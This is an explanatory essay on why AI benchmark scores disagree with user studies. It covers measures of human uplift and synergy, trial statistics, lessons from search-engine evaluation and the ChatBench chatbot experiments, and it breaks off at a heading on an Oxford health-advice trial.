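# Why AI benchmark scores and user studies disagree, and what this means for measuring human uplift

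## What a benchmark measures, what a user study measures, and what uplift is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers run on an AI model without a human user. Most of the figures that companies publish with a new model come from benchmarks, and they can badly mislead readers, who tend to take them as a guide to what people will be able to do with the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pass medical licensing exams. Yet when Oxford researchers asked members of the public to work through medical scenarios, those who could consult such a model did no better than those who relied on their usual sources.

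Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, found this gap long before chatbots, in search engines, recommenders, typing aids and dictation software. It now matters for safety too, because governments and AI companies want to know whether a model would help a novice build a weapon or break into a network. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators often test the model alone instead. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the capability levels at which the company considers that a model may pose a severe risk, and it allows staff to use automated benchmarks to confirm that a new version of a model is still below those levels. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of a model alone and tests of people using it answer different questions. They would use benchmarks for cheap screening and reserve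 trials with participants mainly for models close to release.

### The three scores

The AI-alone score is how well the model does on a task by itself. The human-alone score is how well people do on the same task without the AI under study, though usually with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Assisted performance is how well people do when they may use the AI.

Uplift is assisted performance minus the human-alone score, or the ratio of the two. The difference can be zero or negative. Synergy is assisted performance minus the better of the AI-alone and human-alone scores, so it is positive only when the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review pooling many experiments, calls uplift "human augmentation" and notes that many studies measure it, while most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams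 have synergy in mind.

Seven clinical studies reanalysed in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) have all three scores. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, then gave a final answer. The last two columns below are differences between the rounded accuracies.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Assisted | Uplift | Synergy |
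|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Spine X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

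All seven studies show uplift, but only three show synergy. A hospital that saw only the first and third columns for the bleeding study would correctly conclude that the AI helps doctors, but it would miss that the AI alone did better than doctors using it (second column). On spine X-rays, humans alone and the AI alone scored nearly the same, and the combination beat both by nine points. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the AI-alone score.

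For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call for every study of harmful uses to include three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Experimenters need the AI-alone condition to tell whether participants contributed anything or simply passed on the model's output, and the people-alone condition as a baseline for calculating uplift. For example, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to break a cyberattack into discrete tasks and compare language models' performance on each with that of experts. It concluded that the models might raise a novice's capability on a limited number of tasks. But as the institute noted, it had no baseline of novices working without a model, so its conclusion rests on expert judgment about what novices can do.

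Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, and the two can rank tools differently. A tool that raises success from 2% to 10% adds eight points and multiplies success by five, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% adds forty points but multiplies it by only 1.8. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio for harmful tasks because it is easy to interpret and has no unit. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a zero in a small sample may not be a true zero. If one novice in ten can do the task unaided, a group of ten will contain no successes about a third of the time. For quality scores, the ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10 is a doubling, but the same answers on a scale of 1 to 11 rise from 3 to 5, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio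 is safest for success rates, and even then it should be reported with the two underlying rates.

### Trials, intervals and the two ratios

Because the clinicians looked at each case twice, part of their gain could come from the second look. To rule that out, experimenters use a randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which they randomly assign participants or tasks to have access to the AI or not. Those without access form the control arm. With enough participants, random assignment spreads skill and motivation about evenly across both groups, so a difference in results can be attributed to AI access.

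Suppose 100 people attempt a task without AI and 40 succeed, while 100 others attempt it with AI and 60 succeed. Uplift is the difference between the success rates, 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. (Medical statisticians say "risk" even when the outcome is good.) The odds ratio compares successes per failure, which are 60/40, or 1.5, with AI and 40/60, or 0.67, without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. People with AI were 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so reading the odds ratio as "more than twice as likely" overstates the effect. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but can differ greatly when it is common. For example, a rise from 80 to 96 successes in 100 has a risk ratio of 1.2 and an odds ratio of 6.

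A repeat of the trial with 200 new people would probably not give exactly 40 and 60. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect about 95% of the time if the trial were repeated many times. Here it runs from about 6 to 34 points. With the same success rates but only ten people in each arm, it would run from roughly −23 to +63 points, which is compatible with anything from serious harm to an enormous benefit. An interval that includes zero therefore does not show that the AI makes no difference, and often means that the trial was too small to tell.

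### An accounting formula for assisted performance

Between a model's score and a person's result stand at least two steps. The person has to get a right answer out of the model, which researchers call elicitation, and then has to adopt it. Whether a user adopts the model's advice is called reliance, and it needs two measurements, one for right advice and one for wrong. For tasks with a single right answer, a short formula puts these steps together:

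T = c[u + (1 − u)h] + (1 − c)(1 − v)h

T is the user's accuracy with assistance. The conversation yields a right answer with probability c. The user adopts right advice with probability u and wrong advice with probability v. Otherwise, the user relies on their own judgment, which is right with probability h.

The first half covers conversations that produce a right answer. Either the user takes it, or the user turns it down and may still be right unaided. The second half covers conversations that produce a wrong answer, where the user comes out right only by rejecting the advice and then judging correctly. Here are some invented numbers, with h = 0.40 and v = 0.60 throughout:

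| Invented case | c | u | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.754 |
| The conversation yields right answers more often | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.787 |
| Users adopt right advice more often | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.808 |
| Users describe the problem poorly | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.589 |

If the model's AI-alone score is also 0.90, the starting point has an uplift of 0.354 and a synergy of −0.146, so users benefit greatly from the model but still do worse than it would alone. The last row is the important one for interpreting benchmarks. Users leave out half the facts, which lowers c to 0.65 and reduces uplift by almost half. The same model's AI-alone score is still 0.90, because the benchmark always supplies a complete, well-worded question.

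Here, a one-point increase in c raises T slightly more than a one-point increase in u. But c is already 0.90, so it can rise by only 0.10. Raising c to 1 with the same users would bring T to only 0.82, whereas T would reach 0.916 if users accepted every right answer from the current model.

Subtracting h from both sides and tidying up gives the uplift directly:

T − h = c·u·(1 − h) − (1 − c)·v·h

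The first term is what users gain by adopting right advice on questions they would have got wrong, and the second is what they lose by adopting wrong advice on questions they would have got right. The same model, relied on in the same way, helps experts less than novices because experts have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. For an expert with h = 0.90 and the starting values for everything else, uplift is 0.009, down from 0.354 at the starting value of h. It turns negative if c falls below about 0.885.

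The reliance terms can be estimated from real data. In the knee MRI study in Campagner and colleagues, the AI was right and the radiologist wrong in 284 of 1,548 decisions, and the radiologist switched to the right answer in 46 of them, or 16%. In the spine X-ray study, the orthopedists switched in 38 of 47 such cases, or 81%. When the clinician was right and the AI wrong, the radiologists switched to the wrong answer 9% of the time and the orthopedists 10%. The difference in how often clinicians switched to the AI's right answer therefore explains most of the gap between the uplift of 0.01 in the knee study and 0.09 in the spine study. Because the studies also differed in task, clinicians and AI system, we can't tell from them why the orthopedists were more willing to switch.

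The formula has no term for time, so it gives the same result whether an assistant gets people to an answer in half an hour or three hours. It also omits physical skill, which matters when the task is to grow cells rather than name a disease, and the rest of the job, such as treating the patient after a correct diagnosis. It makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that users are as good on questions where the advice is wrong as on those where it is right, which fails if the same cases are hard for both the user and the assistant. The second is that the conversation does not change the user's own ability, h. Someone who learns from a conversation has a higher h afterwards, and the AI Safety Institute thought language models might help more than web search with coaching and troubleshooting. The Institute also warned that frequent errors might leave novices less capable than before.

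### Four kinds of validity

The formula shows where a benefit can disappear, but not whether a study has measured the benefit properly. Experimenters usually sort the possible faults in a study into four categories, set out in a standard textbook on experiments by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this scheme to AI, adds a fifth principle on transparency, and derives 33 guidelines from all five.

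A measure has construct validity if it captures the ability researchers intend it to capture. A study meant to assess writing quality might instead score word count or grammar. Language models readily produce long, grammatical text, so AI access would raise those scores even if the writing got no better. Benchmark scores also lack construct validity when readers treat them as a measure of what users can do, though they may measure the model's knowledge very well.

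Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that the AI caused the difference between the groups. The most familiar threat to it in AI trials is that the control group uses AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that control participants may use commercial chatbots after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own. Even participants who follow the rules may encounter AI through a search engine. If the AI helps, this leakage makes the measured uplift too small.

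External validity is whether a result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials. One had wanted to know how AI affects legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. The problem is worse in studies of misuse, where researchers can't recruit actual terrorists and have to use students or professionals instead.

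Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. According to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon, some of them using a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the plans detailed scores, which provide more information per person than a count of successes, so the very wide interval calculated above for ten people per arm does not apply directly. But with groups this small, a few unusually able participants in either group could still change its average a lot.

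Researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05. They think missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so they ask for trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Both positions are reasonable for the cases their proponents have in mind. Researchers can wait for a second trial before accepting that AI makes office workers more productive, but developers often have to decide whether to release a model that might help with pathogens before a second trial can be done.

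Improving one kind of validity can damage another. Paskov and colleagues report that long trials in real workplaces resemble ordinary use more closely than short laboratory sessions do, but they also give participants more chances to share tips or use AI when they shouldn't.

### The dispute over the word "uplift"

People who work on AI disagree about what uplift means. The AI Safety Institute's human uplift evaluations assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Paskov and colleagues use the term for studies of any effect of AI access on human performance, including in education and office work. They call it a "misnomer" because some of these studies find no improvement. A forum post titled *we need to get serious about uplift studies* is mainly about how long a person with AI takes to finish a task.

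Companies also differ in how they use "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that Anthropic uses the word mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, without defining a method. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next. This second meaning involves no human user, so a company could report such "uplift" from benchmarks alone. The guidelines instead use "treatment effect", which does not assume an improvement.

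Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) give the most precise definition of uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They define CBRN uplift as the increase a model gives in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, beyond what public tools provide. They distinguish generative uplift, the gain when people write a plan with the model from the start, from revisionist uplift, the gain when people use it to improve a plan they already have. They count uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. This definition is much narrower than most, so a model could fail to meet it and still make many people better at their jobs.

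Others doubt that a single figure for uplift is the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that the notion of uplift "is not well defined" and argues that trials should describe how AI changes what people do rather than test whether uplift occurred. The AI confused the study's volunteers by inventing details of the laboratory equipment, which comparing success rates alone would not have shown. The objection is strong when a trial is small and the task is long. But anyone deciding whether to release a model still needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which a description of behaviour does not provide.

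All of these disagreements involve the choice of baseline, meaning what the AI is compared with. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had autocomplete before the coding assistant Copilot, so any measured benefit of Copilot is a benefit over autocomplete. The control groups in Amazon's study had a traditional search engine. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers what other publicly available models can do, and regards the added risk as probably low if they are equally capable and have few safeguards. A new model could therefore show large uplift by Amazon's comparison and almost none by Google's. The baseline also changes over time. If a laboratory repeats an old trial today and lets the control group search the web, some searches will return AI-written answers, so the measured uplift may shrink even if the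 model has improved.

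## What search-engine research found when it tested its benchmarks on people

In many uplift trials, the control group uses a web search engine. Search engines have their own benchmarks, which are much older than those for chatbots. From 2000 onwards, several research groups tested whether engines that scored higher on these benchmarks also helped people find more. Their results conflicted for most of a decade, partly because the experiments were small and partly because people search differently when an engine returns poor results.

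### How to score a search engine without users

The standard method for testing search engines, called batch evaluation, goes back to studies at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. Researchers build a test collection from a fixed set of documents, a list of topics, and human assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. They run each topic through the engine as a query and compare the results with the judgments. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supplies shared collections so that laboratories can compare engines on the same material.

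Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of the collection's relevant documents that the engine returned. Researchers mostly use a third measure, average precision, because unlike the other two it depends on the order of the results.

Suppose a collection holds four relevant documents on a topic. Engine A returns six results, of which the first, third and sixth are relevant, so its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/4. Average precision uses the precision of the results up to and including each relevant one, which here is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The relevant document that the engine missed counts as zero, so the average of the four numbers is 0.54. Engine B returns the same six documents with the three relevant ones at the top, so its average is 0.75 (from 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and zero). Engine B scores 38% higher, yet anyone who reads all six results will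 find the same three relevant documents with either engine. Averaging over many topics gives mean average precision, the figure that most of the experiments below started from.

### The experiment of 2000

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first looked for the ranking method with the best batch score. Their baseline was a traditional formula that ranks a document highly if the query words are frequent in it and rare elsewhere. On 14 topics from earlier TREC rounds, a newer formula called Okapi raised average precision by 81%, from 0.21 to 0.39.

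They then gave six new topics to 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each topic had several possible answers, such as the countries that import Cuban sugar, and searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different ones as they could in old *Financial Times* articles. Everyone used the traditional formula for three topics and Okapi for the other three, through the same interface.

Searchers found 33% of the known answers with the traditional formula and 39% with Okapi. This relative gain of 18.2% was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). If the two formulas were equally useful, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 23 of every 100 such experiments.

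Okapi's 81% advantage in the batch test came from the old topics. When Hersh and his team reran the test on the six topics that people had searched, Okapi scored only 17.6% higher than the traditional formula. That almost exactly matched the gain in what people found, which was not significant. The new topics had about three times as many relevant documents each, which may have made them easier for the traditional formula.

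The close match between those two averages is partly luck, though. Essentially all of the searchers' gain came from the Cuban sugar topic, where Okapi's batch score was 39% higher. On a topic about declining birth rates, its batch score was more than four times as high, but searchers did no better. On two other topics, Okapi scored 26% and 57% worse, but searchers did no worse. The batch scores therefore didn't predict which topics people would do better on. It is also unclear why the sugar topic stood out. It had only 16 relevant documents, the fewest of the six, and Hersh and colleagues suspect that this amplified random differences in how people searched.

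Okapi may still have helped, even though the result wasn't statistically significant. Calculated from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval for its benefit runs from roughly −4 to +16 percentage points, and at the top of that range people would be finding almost 50% more. The study had 24 searchers but only six topics, which gave it little statistical power to support a claim about search in general.

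Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, repeated the test with a different task, answering factual questions. The better engine had a mean average precision of 0.35 against 0.27, about 30% higher. As before, there were 24 participants, and they did not answer significantly more questions with the better engine.

### Where better rankings stop helping

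Both experiments compared only two engines, so they could not show whether people would benefit from a much larger improvement. Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, tested this by correcting randomly chosen mistakes in a real system's output until it reached a target accuracy between 50% and 98%. Their accuracy measure, bpref, is the average share of irrelevant text ranked below each piece of relevant text. They hired 33 people to find every part of the answer to questions such as which US states and territories hold caucuses instead of primaries. The study covered 45 topics and set no time limit.

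Better rankings helped people, but unevenly. The average time per topic fell from 58 minutes with the worst lists to 40 with the best, and the share of answers found rose from 38% to 56%. The amount people found per minute rose steeply between 50% and 60% accuracy, changed little from 60% to 90%, and rose steeply again up to 98%. The real system averaged 62%, so for many topics an ordinary improvement would have fallen in the range where people gained little. Allan and colleagues estimated that on the topics their system already handled well, accuracy would have to improve by 25–40% before users gained anything.

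The exact shape of that curve is uncertain. The lists at 50% accuracy came from only eight topics, all hard for the original system, while those at 98% came from easier topics. The researchers partly addressed this problem by analysing hard and easy topics separately, and they saw the same trends in both. However, the low end of the curve is still based on only 32 searches.

People given nearly perfect ranked lists and unlimited time still stopped after finding little more than half of the answers, because they thought they had finished. This result does not depend on the curve. A better ranking can't fix the problem, because users misjudge when to stop.

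The most discouraging result for the benchmarks came from *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006), which gave 30 people artificial result lists with a mean average precision between 0.55 and 0.95, on 50 topics. When participants had to find one relevant document as fast as possible, list quality made no significant difference to their speed. When they had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could, better lists helped only a little.

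A reader who replied to Tunkelang's blog post *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (2008) objected that real TREC systems scored only about 0.3 to 0.35, so even the worst lists in the experiment were far better than anything in use. The objection is fair, because if the benefit levels off as scores rise, an experiment that starts at 0.55 may miss the range where improvements matter most. But high starting scores can't explain the two earlier results, since those engines scored between 0.27 and 0.35.

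Turpin and Scholer came to suspect that their choice of measure was the problem. An engine can raise its average precision by finding a tenth or fiftieth relevant document, which doesn't help someone who needs only one. In *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, Scholer and Turpin (2009) therefore built lists of ten results in which assessors had rated the first result irrelevant, relevant or highly relevant. The other nine places had the same pattern of ratings in every list. Participants had to find one useful document for an impatient boss. Scholer (2012) reported their median times in a talk, *The Psychophysics of Search*. They took 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 81 when it was relevant and 71 when it was highly relevant. So when the researchers scored lists by what the task required, higher scores did mean faster searches.

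Some of the remaining disagreement arose because participants and TREC assessors judged relevance differently. The assessors accept a document if any part of it would belong in a report on the topic. In a separate exercise, Scholer and Turpin asked participants to judge the relevance of documents shown one at a time. Nineteen "generous" participants accepted more than half of the documents that the assessors had rejected. A first result that the assessors considered relevant saved these people only about 3 seconds, which wasn't a significant difference, but saved stricter participants about 15 seconds. An engine that avoids documents the benchmark counts as wrong doesn't help much if the user is happy with those documents.

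### How people make up for a poor engine

When search results are poor, people can type another query, read more carefully or settle for less. *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008) studied these responses by secretly giving some participants worse Google results. Each of the 36 participants searched on 12 topics for "good information sources" to give to a boss, with a $40 prize for whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone got normal results for the first four topics. For the next four, one group saw results starting from Google's 300th place, presented as if they were the top of the list. A second group saw the same poor results with an occasional better page mixed in, and a third continued with ordinary Google.

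Neither sabotaged group found significantly fewer good sources or took significantly longer than the control group. The group with consistently bad results entered about one more query every four minutes than the control group. Both sabotaged groups also picked out a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens. The same thing may have happened in the 2001 question-answering experiment. Smith and Kantor point out that users of the weaker engine sent three times as many queries to get about as many right answers.

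When people ask the engine again, they raise c in the accounting formula for assisted performance above what the engine delivers on the first attempt. An experimenter who counts only correct answers will miss the extra effort this takes.

Smith and Kantor's data don't quite support their conclusion that people with the sabotaged engines were as successful as the others. Relative to the control group, people with consistently bad results found an estimated 0.6 fewer good sources per search; the average across the whole experiment was 1.7. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 fewer to 0.2 more, so a large loss is possible. The share of bad sources among those they chose also rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group, a significant change. They did compensate for the bad results, but partly by accepting worse sources. The control group may also have made the others look good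 by making less effort, since people who see plenty of good sources can pick a few and stop.

### When the benchmark did predict what people found

In *The Good and the Bad System*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008) reported the clearest evidence in favour of test collections. They thought earlier experiments had failed because an engine that is better on average can be worse on many individual topics. So for each of 56 topics, they compared three engines and kept the ones with the highest and lowest average precision. Fifty-six students then had seven minutes per topic to search for relevant documents, without knowing which engine they were using.

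The better engines averaged 0.20 and the worse ones 0.05. With the better engine, students saved 3.4 relevant documents per topic instead of 2.2 and found the first one sooner. Students again seemed to compensate for the worse engine. They typed more queries (4.1 against 3.3) and read further down the results, to about the eighth instead of the third, before reaching a document worth saving. This time the extra effort did not close the gap.

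Al-Maskari's team then sorted the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap between the two engines:

| Gap between engines | Average precision, worse engine | Average precision, better engine | Relevant documents saved, worse engine | Relevant documents saved, better engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.16 | 5.00 |
| Second largest | 0.04 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 4.08 |
| Third largest | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 2.49 |
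| Smallest | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 1.98 |

The advantage shrinks as the engines get closer, and in the last row it is no longer statistically significant, although students still saved 23% more documents. The first two rows fit a benefit that levels off as the gap grows, since students saved 1.9 extra documents when the gap in average precision was 0.15 and 1.8 when it was 0.42. This comparison is rough because the groups contain different topics. A plausible reason for the levelling off is that the number of results students saved differed between the two engines only within the first ten places. Average precision also counts improvements further down, where few people look.

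Sorting the topics by relative gap instead helps reconcile this experiment with the earlier ones. In the group with the smallest relative gap, the better engine scored about 30% higher (0.14 against 0.11). Students saved 2.5 documents with it and 2.3 with the other engine, which was not a significant difference. The two engines in the 2001 experiment were also about 30% apart. Al-Maskari and colleagues suggest that many of the earlier failures were noise, because the large differences between users can hide a small difference between engines.

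There are two reasons to be careful with their result. Choosing the best and worst engine separately for each topic produced a fourfold difference in average score, far larger than in most choices between real engines. And the main count included only documents that TREC's assessors had marked relevant, so the benchmark and the user study relied on the same relevance judgments. When the researchers counted everything that students saved, students still saved more with the better engines over all 56 topics (5.3 documents against 4.0), but the pattern disappeared in the groups of 14.

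### Putting users back into the test

By 2010, search researchers had a reasonable explanation for the conflict. In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues reviewed the experiments and noticed that studies giving each person one engine at a time mostly found weak effects, while studies letting people choose between two engines' results found clear ones. One method of the second kind, interleaving, merges two engines' results into one list and counts which engine's results people click. Users consistently favoured the better engine, even when the difference was small. This fits Smith and Kantor's observation that people compensate for a bad engine. When both engines' results are in the same list, users have no separate bad engine to compensate for, and differences between people and topics largely cancel out.

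Sanderson and colleagues showed 296 online workers pairs of result lists from 19 TREC entries. The workers preferred the list with the higher benchmark score in about 65% of comparisons and the lower-scoring list in about 27%. Agreement with the benchmark rose to 72% when one list contained nothing relevant. But as the researchers acknowledge, choosing the better of two lists is different from finding what one needs, and an engine that wins the comparison may not improve the outcome of the search.

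Others tried to make the test collection more realistic. Each TREC topic normally comes with one official query, but people phrase the same need in many ways. In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (2015), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues rewrote 180 TREC topics as short stories and asked online workers what they would type first. One story describes a city with a new zero-waste policy and a reader who wants to know which recycling projects have succeeded. After removing unreliable answers, the researchers had about 44 queries per topic from 98 workers. For the recycling story, these ranged from "successful recycling projects", which 11 people typed, to "council website".

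They then ran the queries through two ranking methods, added the scores of past TREC entries, and calculated how much of the variation in average precision each factor could explain after allowing for the others. Query wording accounted for 55%, the choice of system for 20% and the topic for 14%. Each percentage is calculated from a different total, so they need not add up to 100%. A conventional batch test holds query wording constant, much as an AI benchmark does with its well-worded questions, even though wording was the largest of the three factors.

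The 55% may be somewhat too high because Bailey and colleagues counted documents that assessors had never seen as irrelevant. The workers' queries turned up many such documents, so some unusual wordings probably scored worse than they deserved. Fixing this would be expensive, because a collection with dozens of queries per topic brings up many more documents for people to judge. The researchers suggest using cheaper online assessors, or measures that still work when some judgments are missing.

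## From the test question to the user's answer: what is lost in conversation

Search researchers found that the wording of a query affected the results more than the choice of engine did. Chatbot users have even more freedom, because they can phrase a question however they like, spread it over several messages and argue with the reply. Two trials recorded such conversations in enough detail to show where right answers get lost. In one, online workers answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. In the other, members of the public used a chatbot to decide what to do about an illness.

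One of the exam questions is which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. The answer is 559, which rounds to 600. In a benchmark, the model receives the whole question with its four options. Suppose a user instead types "which numbers round to 500?" The model correctly replies that whole numbers from 450 to 549 do, but it doesn't pick an option because the user never mentioned any. The user still has to notice that 559 is outside the range and choose it. The right answer can get lost when the user words the question, the model replies, the user reads the reply, or the user decides.

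### Exam questions with a chatbot

The rounding question comes from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment to measure how well people did alone, the model did alone, and people did with the model. It built on HALIE, a project in which Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should test language models together with their users, and tried this on five types of task. HALIE included only 30 MMLU questions.

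The main trial had 650 paid online workers in the United States, who were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller and weaker one. Everyone answered three questions alone and then nine with the unnamed chatbot. The "direct" group could use the chatbot straight away, while the "answer-first" group had to answer each question alone before consulting it. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents per right answer.

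Participants had to send at least one message per question, and the website stopped them from copying and pasting the question text, because anyone who pastes the question reproduces the benchmark. Chang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people with a real question usually have it in their heads rather than in text they could paste. That is true of most everyday questions, but a student with a worksheet could paste the question and would probably lose less than the participants did.

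The models were scored on their own in two ways. The letter-only method, common on public leaderboards, requires the model to answer with a single letter. In the free-text method, the model gets the question and its options with no further instructions and can reply in any form, and a second model identifies which option it chose. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the direct group in the last column.

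| Subject | Model | User alone | Model, letter-only | Model, free-text | User with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| High-school maths | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
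| High-school maths | Llama | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| College maths | Llama | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Physics | Llama | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The letter-only score differed from assisted accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. It was too low in eight of the ten rows, with the largest gap for Llama on elementary maths, where it was 0.43 and users reached 0.86. This is probably because a model allowed to write only one letter can't work through a sum, and users never impose that limit. The free-text score differed by 10 points on average, so about half of the disagreement came from how the testers questioned the model.

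The other half depended on the model. People using GPT-4o scored significantly below the model's free-text score in every subject except moral scenarios. People using Llama roughly matched their model, and on moral scenarios they beat it by 23 points. People alone scored 0.79 on moral scenarios, so Llama users would have done at least as well there without it. GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points on the free-text score to 9 in the direct group and 5 in the answer-first group. A company deciding whether a small, cheap model is good enough might well choose differently depending on which of these figures it saw.

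The model's score also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the free-text score and assisted accuracy was about 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each question had only a handful of users, which lowers any correlation, but Chang and colleagues calculated that this noise alone would have left it at 0.88 or more. The correlation with users' improvement over people working alone was even lower, about 0.26. Part of this further drop comes from noise, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. Even a prediction that combined the model's score with that of people working alone reached a correlation of only 0.63 in the direct group and 0.55 in the answer-first group.

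### Users leave things out, and users catch mistakes

To find out why, Chang and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

In over 300 conversations with GPT-4o, the user got a question wrong that the model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. The model gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these users hadn't restated the exam question. They had typically asked a related but different one, often leaving out a fact that the calculation needed. The pattern was similar with Llama, which gave the right answer in 23% of the failed conversations. Most of the loss was therefore in elicitation, and a smaller part was in reliance,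 where the model gave users the right answer but they chose another.

The gains came from questions that users got right but the model alone almost never did. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, so the user's wording or follow-up messages had drawn it out. In the rest, users overruled a wrong or unclear reply. Some knew the answer, but with four options to choose from, others must have guessed.

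Both effects occurred with both models, and their balance explains the results in the table. GPT-4o made few mistakes that users could catch, so careless wording lowered users' scores more than correcting mistakes raised them. Users scored lower than GPT-4o on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. Llama made many more mistakes, and its users scored lower than the model on 39% of questions and higher on 44%.

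People in the answer-first group answered each question alone and then with the chatbot, which gives two terms of the accounting formula for assisted performance. With the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers, which corresponds to c·u, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones, which corresponds to (1 − c)·v. People working alone averaged about 57% across the subjects, so these rates imply a gain of 23 points from the corrections and a loss of 6 from the new errors. The resulting assisted accuracy is 74%, close to the 73% that the group actually averaged. At the same rates, the chatbot would stop helping anyone who gets more than about 84% right unaided. Real experts would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, because they are better at recognising bad advice.

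A pilot suggests that the second look alone explains very few of the corrections. In 63 of the 66 cases where a participant changed a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer matched the chatbot's.

### The Oxford health-advice trial

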